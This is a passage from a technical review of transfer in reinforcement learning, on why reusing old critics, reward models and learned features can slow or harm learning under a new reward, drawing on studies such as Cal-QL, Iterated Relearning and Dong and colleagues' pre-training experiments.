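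The proof requires both agents to see the same sequence of experiences, a condition that *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls unrealistically strict. The initial Q-values also matter. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave an agent in a 25-by-25 grid the best possible potential, which is the true optimal value of every state. With this shaping bonus, the best actions are worth exactly zero and all others are worth less. If the estimates also start at zero, the estimate for a best action stays equal to those for untried actions after the agent tries it, so the agent tries those too. Starting the estimates slightly below zero solves the problem, because the estimate for a best action then rises above the others the first time the agent tries it.

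Initial values that depend only on the state cannot favour one action over another at the start. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) initialises its critic this way. It trains a network to predict the value of each state under a policy that imitates the demonstrations, then copies that prediction to every action. The Q-values of a pre-trained SAC agent also depend on the action. They combine the old value of the state, which works like Φ, with a ranking of the actions by the old reward, which Wiewiora's proof does not cover.

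Shaping can be extended to reflect the ranking of actions by giving each state-action pair its own potential and adding $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$ to the reward. In *Transfer Reinforcement Learning for Differing Action Spaces via Q-Network Representations*, Beck, Rajasekharan and Tran (2022) built such potentials from an old agent's Q-values. They removed some of the available actions but kept the reward the same. Learning appeared faster in a task with a few discrete actions, though the error bars were wide, and no better in one with continuous actions.

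When the reward changes, if the old Q-values were exact for the policy the agent follows, $\gamma Q^{\text{aux}}(s',a') - Q^{\text{aux}}(s,a)$ equals $-r^{\text{aux}}$ on average. Starting from the old critic and learning the target reward then amounts to starting from zero and learning $r^{\text{tgt}} - r^{\text{aux}}$. Copying the critic saves work only if this difference is easier to learn than the target reward. For the robots, the difference is probably not easier to learn, because it depends on both the distance moved and the direction of the goal.

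### How the actor inherits the error

If the reward critic equals the true target value plus an error *E*, the slope that SAC's actor climbs towards higher estimates is

$$\nabla_a Q^r = \nabla_a Q^{\text{tgt}} + \nabla_a E.$$

The actor learns from how the critic's value changes with the action, so an error that is the same for every action does not affect it. But the error of a critic pre-trained on a displacement reward rises with speed in most directions, which pushes the actor to move fast wherever the goal is. If engineers copy only the critic, it trains the new actor to move fast. If they copy the actor as well, its actions are already near the old critic's maximum, where the gradient is almost zero, so the actor barely moves away from them until the critic changes.

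SAC's entropy bonus may not be enough to make the robot try actions that have low Q-values under the old critic. At SAC's optimum, an action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/α), where α is the entropy weight. If α is 0.2, an action whose Q-value is 2 higher than another's is about 22,000 times as likely. The robot would then almost never try the action with the lower Q-value, and the critic would get almost no data about it.

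A randomly initialised critic also misleads the actor, but its errors have no consistent direction, while an old critic's errors all favour the same behaviour. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* similarly argues for a fresh critic because it lacks the systematic bias that comes from long training on old data.

Bootstrapping also slows the correction of the critic's errors, because the critic learns partly from its own estimates. In its training target, $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, only $r$ comes from the new task. If every estimate is 99 too high and $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 98.01 too high, so the measured error is only 0.99, one hundredth of the real one. An engineer watching the training loss could easily conclude that the critic was nearly right.

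Target networks slow the correction further. To keep training stable, SAC computes $Q(s',a')$ with a lagging copy of the critic. A common setting moves this copy 0.5% of the way towards the main critic at each update. Even if the main critic fits its targets perfectly, each update then multiplies a uniform error by 1 − 0.005 × 0.01. Reducing the error from 99 to 0.1 takes about 138,000 updates. Some algorithms instead replace the whole copy at intervals, and they need 687 replacements for the same reduction.

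These delays are long but finite. Yang and colleagues trained for at least 1.25 million interactions in the static room. At one update per interaction, a uniform error would be gone after about a tenth of that training. Errors that differ between actions could last longer, especially for actions the robot rarely takes. Still, a stale critic accounts more easily for a slow or unsafe start than for a policy that is no safer at the end of training.

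Training the old critic on the new task before updating the actor should remove much of the error. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains simulated humanoids, reuses a critic from an earlier stage but first trains it for 5,000 iterations with the policy fixed, because the critic had learned the values of a different policy. This kind of warm-up can disrupt SAC's automatic tuning of α. In *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), α grew without limit during the warm-up in every task, even from a starting value of 0.01, so it is probably best to hold α fixed until the actor starts learning.

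### When old Q-values help

Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, treat old Q-values as predictions of the new optimal ones and ask when they speed up learning. They measure regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with always acting optimally. In one of their examples, one of *A* actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 1 − *g*. If every action is predicted to be worth 1 − *g*, only the best action's prediction is wrong, but the agent can't tell which action that is. Regret is then of order *A*/*g*, as it would be without predictions. If the only error is instead that one bad action is overrated, regret falls to about 1/*g*. Both cases have one wrong prediction, so the difference in regret comes from which action it affects.

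Their main condition is that the predictions never underrate the best action in any state. (They call this "distillation", in a sense unrelated to training one network to imitate another.) The remaining harm comes from what they call the fooling set, *F*. It consists mainly of the actions that are not optimal but have predicted values at least as high as the best action's true value. For a task with *S* states, *A* actions, *H* steps per episode and *T* steps in total, ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on regret improves from

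$$\sqrt{H^5\,S A\,T} \quad\text{to}\quad \sqrt{H^5\,|F|\,T}.$$

The agent has to learn about the actions in the fooling set and can largely ignore the rest. If the predicted value of the best action is too low, an agent that trusts the predictions can choose the second-best action forever, as in the last row of the table.

Golowich and Moitra's algorithm guards against this by ignoring the predictions for part of training, with the length depending on a parameter λ. It also uses the data so far to keep upper and lower limits on each Q-value, and corrects predictions that fall outside these limits. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.01 makes the bound for misleading predictions ten times as high, but reduces the part of the bound for good predictions that doesn't depend on the fooling set to a tenth. SAC has no such safeguards. It starts from the old critic's estimates and doesn't track how much new evidence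 supports each one.

Tkachuk, Ganapathi Subramanian and Taylor (2021), in *The Effect of Q-function Reuse on the Total Regret*, prove a stronger result, in which regret doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. But as Golowich and Moitra point out, this result assumes that the old values are exactly right everywhere except for one known action at the first step. A new reward usually changes the values of far more states and actions.

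By these standards, a displacement critic is a poor source of predictions for reaching a goal. It probably meets the main condition in most states, because it is optimistic. But a single step hardly affects how far a robot can travel in the long run, so the critic gives almost every action a similar, high value, and most actions fall into the fooling set. The improved bound is then about the same as the bound for learning from scratch. The theory covers small tabular problems without safety costs, so it can't establish what happened in Safety Gym, but it makes it unsurprising that Yang and colleagues mostly observed no transfer.

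## Experiments on pre-trained value functions

*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, released by Dong, Polonsky, Sadigh and Finn in July 2026, compares a copied reward critic with a new one while keeping the policy the same, which Yang and colleagues never did. The experiments use simulated robot arms and keep the reward the same in pre-training and fine-tuning, so they show how much an old critic helps when it has learned the right reward and only the policy it describes is out of date.

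### One policy, two critics

Dong and colleagues used six manipulation tasks. In three, a robot arm must lift a block, move a can or fit a tool onto a square peg, and it gets a reward only for finishing. In the other three, it must arrange coloured cubes, handle a series of objects such as drawers and windows, or solve a "Lights Out" puzzle, and it receives a penalty that shrinks as it completes each part of the task.

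The researchers trained a policy to imitate between 10 and 100 demonstrations, depending on the task, and gave it to two agents. One agent also received a Q-function trained on the demonstrations, while the other's Q-function started with random weights. Both agents then practised the task using EXPO, an algorithm that keeps the imitating policy and trains a second, smaller policy to adjust its actions slightly. At each step, EXPO samples eight actions from the imitating policy, adds an adjusted version of each, and takes the action with the highest Q-value.

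Pre-training the Q-function brought little or no improvement, and in several tasks it made learning worse. Where it sped up early learning, the advantage disappeared as training went on. Dong and colleagues present these results as learning curves, so it is hard to say how large the differences are. They saw the same pattern with 20 updates per step instead of one, and with another algorithm, RLPD.

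A randomly initialised critic did little damage here, although one quickly ruined a good policy in *PIRLNav*. EXPO's design probably explains the difference. Even a random critic can only choose among actions close to those of the imitating policy, so the arm keeps behaving sensibly while the critic learns. Half of every training batch also came from the demonstrations, so the new critic soon learned from the data the old one had been trained on. Both features help the random critic, so an algorithm without them might benefit more from pre-training.

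### A correct forecast for the wrong policy

Dong and colleagues attribute the result to the mismatch between the Q-function of the imitating policy and that of the better policy that fine-tuning is meant to reach.

Suppose a robot can hold a tool by the middle or by the end, and the expected return is its chance of success. The imitating policy succeeds 80% of the time from the middle grip and 30% from the end grip, which the demonstrators rarely used. With practice, the robot could succeed 85% of the time from the middle and 95% from the end. A critic that exactly predicts the imitating policy's returns assigns a higher value to the middle grip, but the best policy uses the end grip.

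The researchers devised a test called preference accuracy to measure this mismatch. For each of many states, they took one action from the imitating policy and one from a reference policy that reinforcement learning had trained to nearly 100% success. They counted how often a critic rated the reference action higher. As a standard for comparison, they averaged ten critics from agents that had solved the task. To give pre-training the best possible conditions, they trained an imitating policy to nearly 100% success and trained its critic until it stopped improving.

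Even then, the pre-trained critic's preferences were fairly close to those of the reference critics but still differed. Dong and colleagues conclude that the agent has to learn the rest by practising. But the gap is probably too small to be the only reason pre-training brought almost no benefit.

They tried three ways of closing the gap before practice began, all of which searched for actions with higher Q-values:

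- training EXPO's adjusting policy on the demonstrations;
- training a separate policy to maximise the Q-values while staying close to the imitating policy;
- changing the imitating policy directly, in the direction that increased the Q-values.

None of the three improved on plain pre-training in success rate or preference accuracy. All relied on the critic to identify better actions, and the critic had learned only from demonstrations.

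The narrow range of actions in the training data may matter more than the mismatch between the auxiliary and target rewards. The researchers found that a single policy's actions in a given state cluster tightly, and that a critic trained on them assigns nearly the same value to every action. Such a critic can predict the return accurately and still be useless for choosing between actions.

The paper's method, Initialization via Policy Ensemble (IPE), makes the critic's training data more varied. It trains several extra policies on the same demonstrations, with different random seeds or different subsets of the data, then runs all the policies in the environment and stores the results for the new critic to learn from. Performance was on average 1.26 times that of the agent with a plain pre-trained critic. The paper gives no such figure for a random critic, but its curves show that IPE did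 better than both. Five extra policies worked best in a comparison that kept the total number of recorded trajectories the same, which suggests that the gain came from variety and not from more data. A drawback is that the robot has to run several policies before fine-tuning starts.

### If the reward had changed as well

If an old critic barely helps even when it was trained on the target reward, it is unlikely to help more when it was trained on a different one. The displacement critic in the navigation tasks was both old and trained on a different reward, so copying it probably gave the robots little benefit.

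The evidence that copying the critic did harm is weaker. The two robot-arm agents usually ended with similar performance, so an outdated policy alone did not hold the critic back for long. If the displacement critic did lasting damage in Safety Gym, most of that damage must have come from the change in reward, and Dong and colleagues did not test the effect of that change.

The critics also learned from different data. SAC interacts with the environment during pre-training and gets a bonus for random actions, so its critic trains on a wider range of actions in each state than a critic trained on a few demonstrations. It should therefore be better at ranking actions. That would help if the reward stayed the same, but after the reward changes, a critic that strongly favours the wrong actions makes the actor worse than one that rates every action about equally.

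A new critic would also lose some of its advantages if the reward changed. The demonstrations in each training batch had correct rewards because the task had not changed. With a new reward, engineers would have to recalculate the stored rewards or discard the data, and the new critic would learn more slowly.

The result applies most directly to the cost critic, because the cost of touching a hazard was the same in both phases of the navigation experiments. If Yang and colleagues copied $Q^c$, its estimates still reflected the displacement policy, so it could overestimate the danger of approaching the goal in a way that is safe only if the robot slows down afterwards.

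An easy way to test the original explanation would be to measure preference accuracy, which here is how often a displacement critic prefers the actions of a robot that reaches the goal safely. If it did so about as often as a critic trained on the target reward, the old $Q^r$ probably would not be the cause of the failure.

### Values on the wrong scale

Even when the reward is unchanged, a pre-trained critic can do harm if its values are too low. Such underestimates are often found in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset. Because the agent cannot test actions missing from the data, its critic tends to overrate them. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a popular algorithm, counters this overestimation by lowering the values of those actions.

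When a CQL agent starts training online, its performance can drop sharply. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai et al., 2023) traced the drop to the scale of the Q-values, because performance recovered as the values rose to their true range. Suppose the agent's usual action is worth 8 and a worse one is worth 5, but the critic estimates their values at 2 and 1. If the agent tries the worse action and the critic raises that estimate to 5, the agent will prefer the worse action until the critic also corrects its estimate for the usual one.

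Nakamoto and colleagues prevent this by putting a floor under the estimates. They call a critic calibrated if, in every state *s* of the dataset,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)\big] \ge V^\mu(s),$$

where π is the agent's policy, $Q_\theta$ is its critic and $V^\mu(s)$ is the true value of a weaker reference policy μ, usually the one that produced the data. If the reference policy is worth 6, the critic must value the agent's usual behaviour at 6 or more, so the clumsy action can't overtake it. Their algorithm, Cal-QL, changes CQL only by no longer pushing an estimate down once it is below $V^\mu(s)$.

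They compared the methods on 11 tasks, including mazes, a kitchen and a robot hand. The average scores, out of 100, were:

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 |
| CQL, then SAC | 42 | 29 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 |
| SAC from scratch | None | 4 |

CQL and Cal-QL started from almost the same score, so the quality of the initial policy can't explain the later gap between them. Calibration mattered most with narrow datasets. With a varied dataset, CQL's values were already on about the right scale, and the two methods performed similarly.

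These agents kept training on the old dataset while they practised. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens without that data. In one kitchen task, CQL and another offline algorithm fell to nearly 0% success and never recovered. Cal-QL recovered but hardly improved on its original performance. The researchers call the initial drop "unlearning" and use "forgetting" only for damage so severe that recovery becomes nearly impossible.

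They trace the collapse to bootstrapping. In the first new episodes, the next state and action often lie outside the old dataset, where conservative training has pushed the values down. Bootstrapping spreads these low values to the states the agent has just visited, which lowers the next round of targets. The critic's error on new data stays small while its error on the old data grows. By the time the values recover, the policy has lost what it learned.

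One remedy, warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL), runs the pre-trained policy unchanged for 5,000 steps and stores the results. It then fine-tunes both the policy and the critic with SAC, using only new data. On a real robot arm inserting a block with pegs, WSRL raised success from 13 out of 20 attempts to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes to collect the first 5,000 steps. A method that learned from scratch with the same offline data still failed every attempt after 50 minutes.

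Zhou and colleagues also tested which parts were worth copying. Copying the policy was crucial for fast learning in the kitchen tasks. Copying the Q-function sped up learning in the mazes but made no difference in some other domains. They suggest it helped in the mazes because the maze data covered a much wider range of behaviour. This limits Dong and colleagues' conclusion, since pre-training a critic can help when the data cover enough alternatives, but it supports their point about narrow data.

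The task stayed the same in both sets of experiments, which Nakamoto and colleagues list as a limitation. If the target reward is larger than the auxiliary reward, a pre-trained critic's values can be too low even without conservative training. A critic pre-trained on a displacement reward is more likely to start with values that are too high, so an early drop in performance would come from overestimation.

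### Letting the old values fade

Mehimeh proposes phasing out old values separately for each state and action. The method, DQInit, chooses actions using a blend of the transferred value $Q^{\varnothing}$ and the agent's own estimate $Q^\theta$:

$$\widetilde{Q}(s,a) = K(s,a)\,Q^\theta(s,a) + \big(1-K(s,a)\big)\,Q^{\varnothing}(s,a), \qquad K(s,a) = \left[\frac{N(s,a)}{m}\right]^p.$$

*N* counts how often the agent has taken that action in similar states, and *m* is the number of visits after which it ignores the old value. The exponent *p* controls how suddenly the weight on the old value drops. In a task where a car must climb a hill, Mehimeh used *m* = 100 and *p* = 10. With these settings, the old value has 99.9% of the weight after 50 visits and still has 65% after 90.

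DQInit gave agents a better start in three simple control tasks. When it only guided the choice of actions, performance often declined later in training. The most stable version also trained the agent's Q-function to match the blend and its policy to resemble the one implied by the old values. The influence on the policy does not fade with visits, so the most successful version did not phase out the old knowledge completely.

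The experiments varied the physics, such as the length of a pole, but kept the reward the same. With a new reward, visit counts could be a poor way to decide when to stop trusting a pre-trained value. If an action was bad under the old reward but good under the new one, the agent would rarely choose it, so its count would stay low and the misleading value would keep nearly all its weight.

### Earlier transfer studies

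Earlier work on deep Q-networks, which learn to play video games from images, raised doubts about transferring value functions. A deep Q-network's early layers extract features from the image, and its last layer turns them into a Q-value for each action. In 2020, Tyo and Lipton, in *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, copied the first two or four of a network's five layers and gave the rest random weights. They tried every pairing of three Atari games, including each game with itself, and ran each setting three times.

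The copied layers made little difference in Berzerk, helped in Krull and hurt in River Raid. When the researchers froze four layers from a network that had mastered River Raid, a new last layer could not learn to play the same game. A suitable last layer existed, because the original network had one, so the difficulty was finding it again by reinforcement learning.

Sabatelli and Geurts (2021), in *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, ran a larger study with ten Atari games for each of two algorithms, replacing only the last layer of each pre-trained network. Transfer was positive in 28 of 90 pairs of games with one algorithm and mostly made little difference with the other. The effect also depended on the direction of transfer. A network trained on Boxing learned Fishing Derby faster than one trained from scratch, but the reverse transfer slowed learning.

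Sabatelli and Geurts also tested Catch, a simple game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball, by transferring networks to the same version of the game they had already mastered. When they trained only the new last layer, the network played well almost immediately. When they trained all the layers, it improved early on but ended up worse than a network trained from scratch. They suggest that the cause was a mismatch between the random last layer and the trained layers. Negative transfer can therefore occur even when the task stays the same, so a change of reward may not be the cause of every failure that follows it.

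One experiment changed only the reward. The new version of Catch gave a reward only after five catches in a row, which happened too rarely for a network trained from scratch to learn anything. A network pre-trained on single catches did learn the task, because it had already learned exactly the skill that the new reward required. By contrast, a robot can earn a reward for displacement without learning to find a goal.

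### A reward model as a critic

When language models are trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, a critic called the value model predicts the final reward after each token, or word fragment, of an answer. Engineers commonly initialise this critic from a reward model, which is trained to score complete answers instead. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that this practice ruined training on mathematics problems that require long reasoning. The answers became much shorter, and accuracy fell from the start.

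The reward model had learned to give a score only at the end of an answer. It gave low scores to unfinished answers, and the lowest to those that had barely begun. A correct value model would not show this steady rise, because the expected final reward does not increase on average just because the answer gets longer. PPO uses the value model *V* to estimate the advantage of each token:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda^l\big(r_{t+l} + V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l})\big).$$

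Here *T* is the length of the answer, and λ reduces the weight of later steps. If *V* rises by 0.01 per token and λ is 0.95, the rise adds about 0.2 to the advantage of an early token but only about 0.08 to that of a token ten steps from the end. PPO then reinforces early tokens more strongly, whether or not they help, and Yuan and colleagues argue that this is why the answers shrank. The reward is unlikely to have caused the shortening, because it came from an automatic check of the final answer alone.

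To repair the value model, they froze the language model, had it generate answers, and trained the value model to predict the answers' rewards. After this, answer length no longer collapsed. They also raised λ to 1 for the value model during the main training, because at 0.95 only 0.6% of the final reward's weight reaches a token 100 tokens before the end. They kept a lower λ for the policy to reduce noise.

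The table gives the percentage of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination that a 32-billion-parameter model solved in one attempt, with a context limit of about 8,000 tokens:

| Training method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| PPO, value model started from a reward model | 5.6% |
| PPO with value pre-training | 29.4% |
| PPO with value pre-training and separate λ | 41.9% |
| GRPO, which has no value model | 35.8% |

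GRPO scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question, so it has no critic to initialise. It did far better than PPO with a badly initialised critic, but worse than PPO with both repairs. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the repaired PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO reached 38.9%. The tables give no measure of spread and have no row for the change of λ without value pre-training, so it is unclear how much that change would help on its own.

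The amount of value pre-training also mattered. After 100 steps of the main training, the model solved 20.6% of the problems when the value model had been pre-trained for 50 steps, 30.1% when it had been pre-trained for 100 and 25.1% for 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the longest pre-training run overfitted. They also saw the value model's error fall quickly at first and then more slowly. They think the value model first corrected its scale and then learned which tokens made success more likely. If so, correcting the scale alone would not be enough to repair an old critic.

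This case weakens the argument that refitting the value network fully protected the pre-trained CPO robots from old values in the navigation experiments. PPO, like CPO, collects new data for every update and keeps refitting its value network, yet the initial values still ruined a good policy. But the robots received a reward for progress at every step, while the language model received a single reward after thousands of tokens. CPO could therefore correct its value network much faster, so old values probably did less damage in the navigation experiments.

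## Features left over from earlier training

Some of the old reward's influence remains after the old critic is replaced, because that reward also shaped the policy network. The network's hidden layers compute features of the robot's surroundings, such as the distance to the nearest hazard. If these features suit displacement better than goal-reaching, the robot may learn the new task poorly even with an accurate critic.

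Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) found that features learned early in training can lower a network's accuracy long after the data that produced them are gone. Yang and colleagues cite this paper, *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by its publication year, 2021, to support their own general explanation.

### Damage that later training did not repair

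Igl and colleagues ran their most controlled test on image classification, because any change to an agent's training also changes which data the agent collects. They trained a network to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten classes. Training lasted 2,500 epochs, or passes through the data. During the first 1,000 epochs they altered the training data in one of three ways:

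- a growing dataset, which began with a small fraction of the photographs and gained more after every epoch;
- wrong labels, which began with a random incorrect label on every photograph and gained a fixed number of correct ones after every epoch;
- noisy labels, which followed the same schedule but drew new incorrect labels each time.

By epoch 1,000 the dataset contained every photograph with its correct label, and the network trained on this full dataset for another 1,500 epochs. The growing dataset simulates an agent that reaches new places as its policy improves. The wrong labels simulate a critic with a constant bias, and the noisy labels simulate a critic whose errors fluctuate.

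| Data in the first 1,000 epochs | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Noisy labels | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Growing dataset | 0.18% | 23.4% |

The network fitted the training photographs almost perfectly in every case, but each alteration made it less accurate on new ones. Test accuracy levelled off during the last 1,500 epochs, so further training on correct data would probably not have closed the gap.

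The wrong labels are the alteration most like a change of reward, because the photographs stay the same while the right answers change. They raised the test error by 30%. The growing dataset raised it by 58% with no wrong labels, so narrow early experience may do more lasting harm than wrong early targets. This comparison is rough because the alterations have no common scale.

### Useful features did more harm than useless ones

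Igl and colleagues explain the damage with their legacy feature hypothesis. When the data change, a network tends to reuse the features it already has instead of learning new ones. For example, a network trained on a few photographs might learn to recognise ships by the blue water around them. This feature still works for most ships in the full dataset, and the network can memorise the exceptions. The training error is then close to zero, so further training does almost nothing to push the network towards a better feature.

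If the hypothesis is right, old features should do lasting harm only when they are relevant to the new data but not the best features for it. A network would not reuse irrelevant features, and it would lose nothing by reusing the best ones. A network that relies on worse features should also need more of them to tell all the photographs apart.

To test the prediction about relevance, the researchers simplified training to two phases. The network trained for 700 epochs with a fixed share of the photographs altered, then for 800 epochs on the correct data. By varying the share between runs, they made the early features anything from nearly useless to ideal. After each phase, they froze the hidden layers, trained a new last layer on the correct data and tested the network on new photographs. The score after the first phase measures how relevant the early features were, and the score after the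 second measures how well the network recovered.

Early features that supported only about 30% accuracy (chance is about 10% with ten classes) did little harm to the final result, but features that supported around 60% led to a marked drop. The networks recovered well from nearly useless features, so it is also unlikely that they had simply become inflexible, for instance because many units had stopped responding to any input.

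Igl and colleagues tested the other prediction by recording the output of the last hidden layer for all 10,000 test photographs and arranging it as a matrix with one row per photograph. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into independent directions in which the photographs differ. The researchers treated each direction as a feature, with a singular value that measures its strength. Singular values of 10, 8 and 0.1 would mean that two features account for nearly all the differences. The values fell off more slowly in the networks that had started from relevant but second-rate features, so these networks relied on more features, as predicted. This evidence is indirect, because it does not show that the extra features were the old ones.

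### Iterated Relearning

The damaged networks still gave correct answers on their training photographs, so the researchers used those answers, without the true labels, to train a fresh network for 1,000 epochs. This student network reached the test accuracy of a network that had never seen altered data, although the damaged network that served as its teacher had not. The fault was in the teacher's features, which the student did not inherit because it copied the teacher's answers but not its weights.

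Iterated Relearning (ITER) applies this form of distillation repeatedly while an agent learns:

1. Train a policy and a value network with an ordinary algorithm, in this case PPO.
2. Create student versions of both networks with random weights.
3. Train the students to imitate the current networks, which act as teachers.
4. Discard the teachers and continue with the students.
5. Repeat from the beginning.

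The students minimise a weighted sum of four losses:

$$w_1 D_{\text{policy}} + w_2 D_{\text{value}} + L_{\text{actor}} + w_3 L_{\text{critic}}.$$

$D_{\text{policy}}$ is the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's action probabilities, and $D_{\text{value}}$ is the squared difference between their value estimates. $L_{\text{actor}}$ and $L_{\text{critic}}$ are the usual actor and critic losses, calculated on the teacher's data. The weight $w_3$ is fixed, but $w_1$ and $w_2$ fall steadily to zero during each round of distillation, so the student moves from imitation to learning from reward. The student never imitates the teacher perfectly, so performance drops when it takes over. The reward losses reduce this drop, and results were worse without them.

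To avoid collecting extra data, the student trains on each batch at the same time as the teacher. The teacher is still changing, but much less than a policy learning from scratch. The length of each round matters. In one task, rounds that were long enough early on became too short once the policy had grown more complex, but doubling their length slowed training from the start.

Igl and colleagues tested ITER on three kinds of task:

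| Task | What the agent does | Result of adding ITER to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Multiroom | Crosses one to four connected rooms, with a new layout in each episode | Higher return, with a larger gain when there were more rooms |
| Boxoban | Moves four boxes onto four targets, with a new layout in each episode | Much faster learning |
| ProcGen | Plays six video games, training on 500 levels of each and testing on new ones | Higher average score on the new levels |

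In Climber, one of the ProcGen games, ITER raised scores on new levels but not on the training levels, as expected if it improved the features. In BigFish it raised both. ITER also improved an agent that already used one of the strongest methods for generalising to new levels. The researchers chose games with a clear gap between training and test performance, so the average gain is weak evidence about games in general. They list five runs per game in one caption and two in another, so the results for single games are uncertain.

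Distillation can help for other reasons, so ITER's success is weaker evidence for legacy features than the photograph experiments are. Igl and colleagues acknowledge that a student network sometimes outperforms an identical teacher even when the data never changed. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) object that the explanation based on changing data lacks a solid theoretical justification. They prove that, for tasks with certain symmetries, averaging several students and training them on a more varied set of states makes distilled policies generalise better. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists ITER among the remedies for plasticity loss, a separate problem in which a network becomes less able to learn anything new.

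### Can a network replace its old features?

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, found that raising the learning rate at the right time can undo the damage. Igl and colleagues, who call it permanent, kept the learning rate constant throughout. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues use the effective learning rate, which is the size of the updates relative to the size of the weights. For plain gradient descent it is $\eta/\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, where η is the nominal rate and $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the overall size of the weights. This formula is exact only for networks whose output stays the same when all their weights are scaled up together. If the weights double in size during training, the effective rate falls to a quarter, and the features may almost stop changing.

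Lyle and colleagues trained networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of the CIFAR-10 photographs for 70 epochs, then on all of them for another 70. They held the size of the weights constant and raised the learning rate again when they added the rest of the data. All three groups reached the same test accuracy. Raising the learning rate without holding the weights' size constant changed the features less and did not close the accuracy gap between the groups. Old features therefore seem to persist because of the usual training settings, and a network can replace them under other settings.

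The same treatment gave mixed results in reinforcement learning. For agents playing Atari games with one update every four steps, repeatedly raising and lowering the rate worked about as well in the end as lowering it once. With more frequent updates, the cycles improved scores in several games but made learning unstable in others. Stopping the cycles after 40 million frames and continuing at a constant rate gave consistent gains.

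A mathematical model helps explain why networks favour old features at all. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, study a simple network in which each input feature has its own pair of weights, one per layer, and their product determines how much the feature counts. Many combinations of features can fit the fine-tuning data. The theory shows that gradient descent picks the combination with the smallest total penalty. For a feature with a small coefficient $z$, the penalty is roughly $z^2/(2\sqrt{k})$, where

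$$\sqrt{k} = 2c(1+\lambda)\Big(1+\sqrt{1+(\hat\beta/c)^2}\Big)+\gamma^2.$$

Here $\hat\beta$ is the feature's coefficient after pre-training, *c* is the scale of the weights before pre-training, and λ describes how that scale is divided between the two layers. The experimenters reset the output weights to size γ before fine-tuning.

If *c* is 0.01 and λ and γ are zero, a feature with a pre-training coefficient of 1 has a $\sqrt{k}$ of about 2.02, against 0.04 for an unused feature. The penalty for using the unused feature is therefore about 50 times as large. If *c* is 1, the penalty is only 1.2 times as large. A preference for old features can therefore arise from gradient descent alone, but its strength depends on the initial weights. The preference is useful if the target task needs only some of the pre-training features. Anguita and colleagues report that the same initial settings affected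 generalisation in image classifiers and small transformers.

*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) found that when networks learned a series of handwritten-digit tasks, their features changed less if successive tasks were more alike. This is consistent with networks reusing features that are still relevant.

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report the closest recent test that uses a reward. They trained a network first on labelled handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. In one setting, the most common digit made up about 41% of the early data and the rarest about 3%. The more uneven the early data, the longer the network later took to learn the rare digits, even when they made up most of the new data.

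Nguyen and colleagues also examined language models trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers in mathematics or programming, and found that the models' internal features barely changed. A linear approximation around the starting weights closely reproduced the final models, with a KL divergence between 0.04 and 0.13, compared with 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained on worked examples. Old features can evidently survive reinforcement learning almost intact. This does not prove that the old features did harm, since a model may keep features because they are good. The earlier training was also supervised, so these experiments do not test a switch from one reward to another.

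### From changing data to a changed reward

Igl and colleagues never switch the reward function in their main experiments. They list three ways in which an agent's training changes while the task stays the same: the agent reaches new states, the true values shift with the policy, and bootstrapping gives the critic moving targets. They measure accuracy, return and learning speed, and none of their tasks has a safety cost. Applying their findings to the navigation robots requires several more steps:

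| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| A network keeps early features that are useful but not the best | Tested by Igl and colleagues on photographs |
| Keeping them lowers performance on new inputs | Tested on photographs, and less directly with ITER |
| A new reward changes what the critic must predict and what the actor must do | Follows from the definitions |
| Displacement features are useful for reaching a goal, but not the best | Inferred |
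| Keeping them makes the robot touch more hazards | Inferred |

The robots' features may fall outside the harmful middle range. Combined with the cost limit, both rewards require features that detect hazards. Lidar readings give the distances to hazards directly, so the pre-trained features may already be close to the best. At the other extreme, the network may have no feature for the direction of the goal. The photograph results suggest that neither extreme does much lasting harm.

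Some features might be only partly useful for the target reward. For example, a robot trained on a displacement reward might learn to detect long stretches of open floor, where it can move fast. This would still help it reach many goals, but would work poorly when the goal is close to a hazard and the robot has to slow down. Nobody has checked whether the robots' networks contained such features.

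A version of the two-phase test could measure this. Engineers would freeze the hidden layers of a displacement-trained policy and train a new last layer to imitate a robot that already reaches the goal safely. If the resulting policy was moderately good but clearly worse than one trained on the target reward, the legacy feature explanation would be plausible. The test would use imitation because reinforcement learning can fail to find a good last layer even when the features are suitable, as Tyo and Lipton saw in River Raid.

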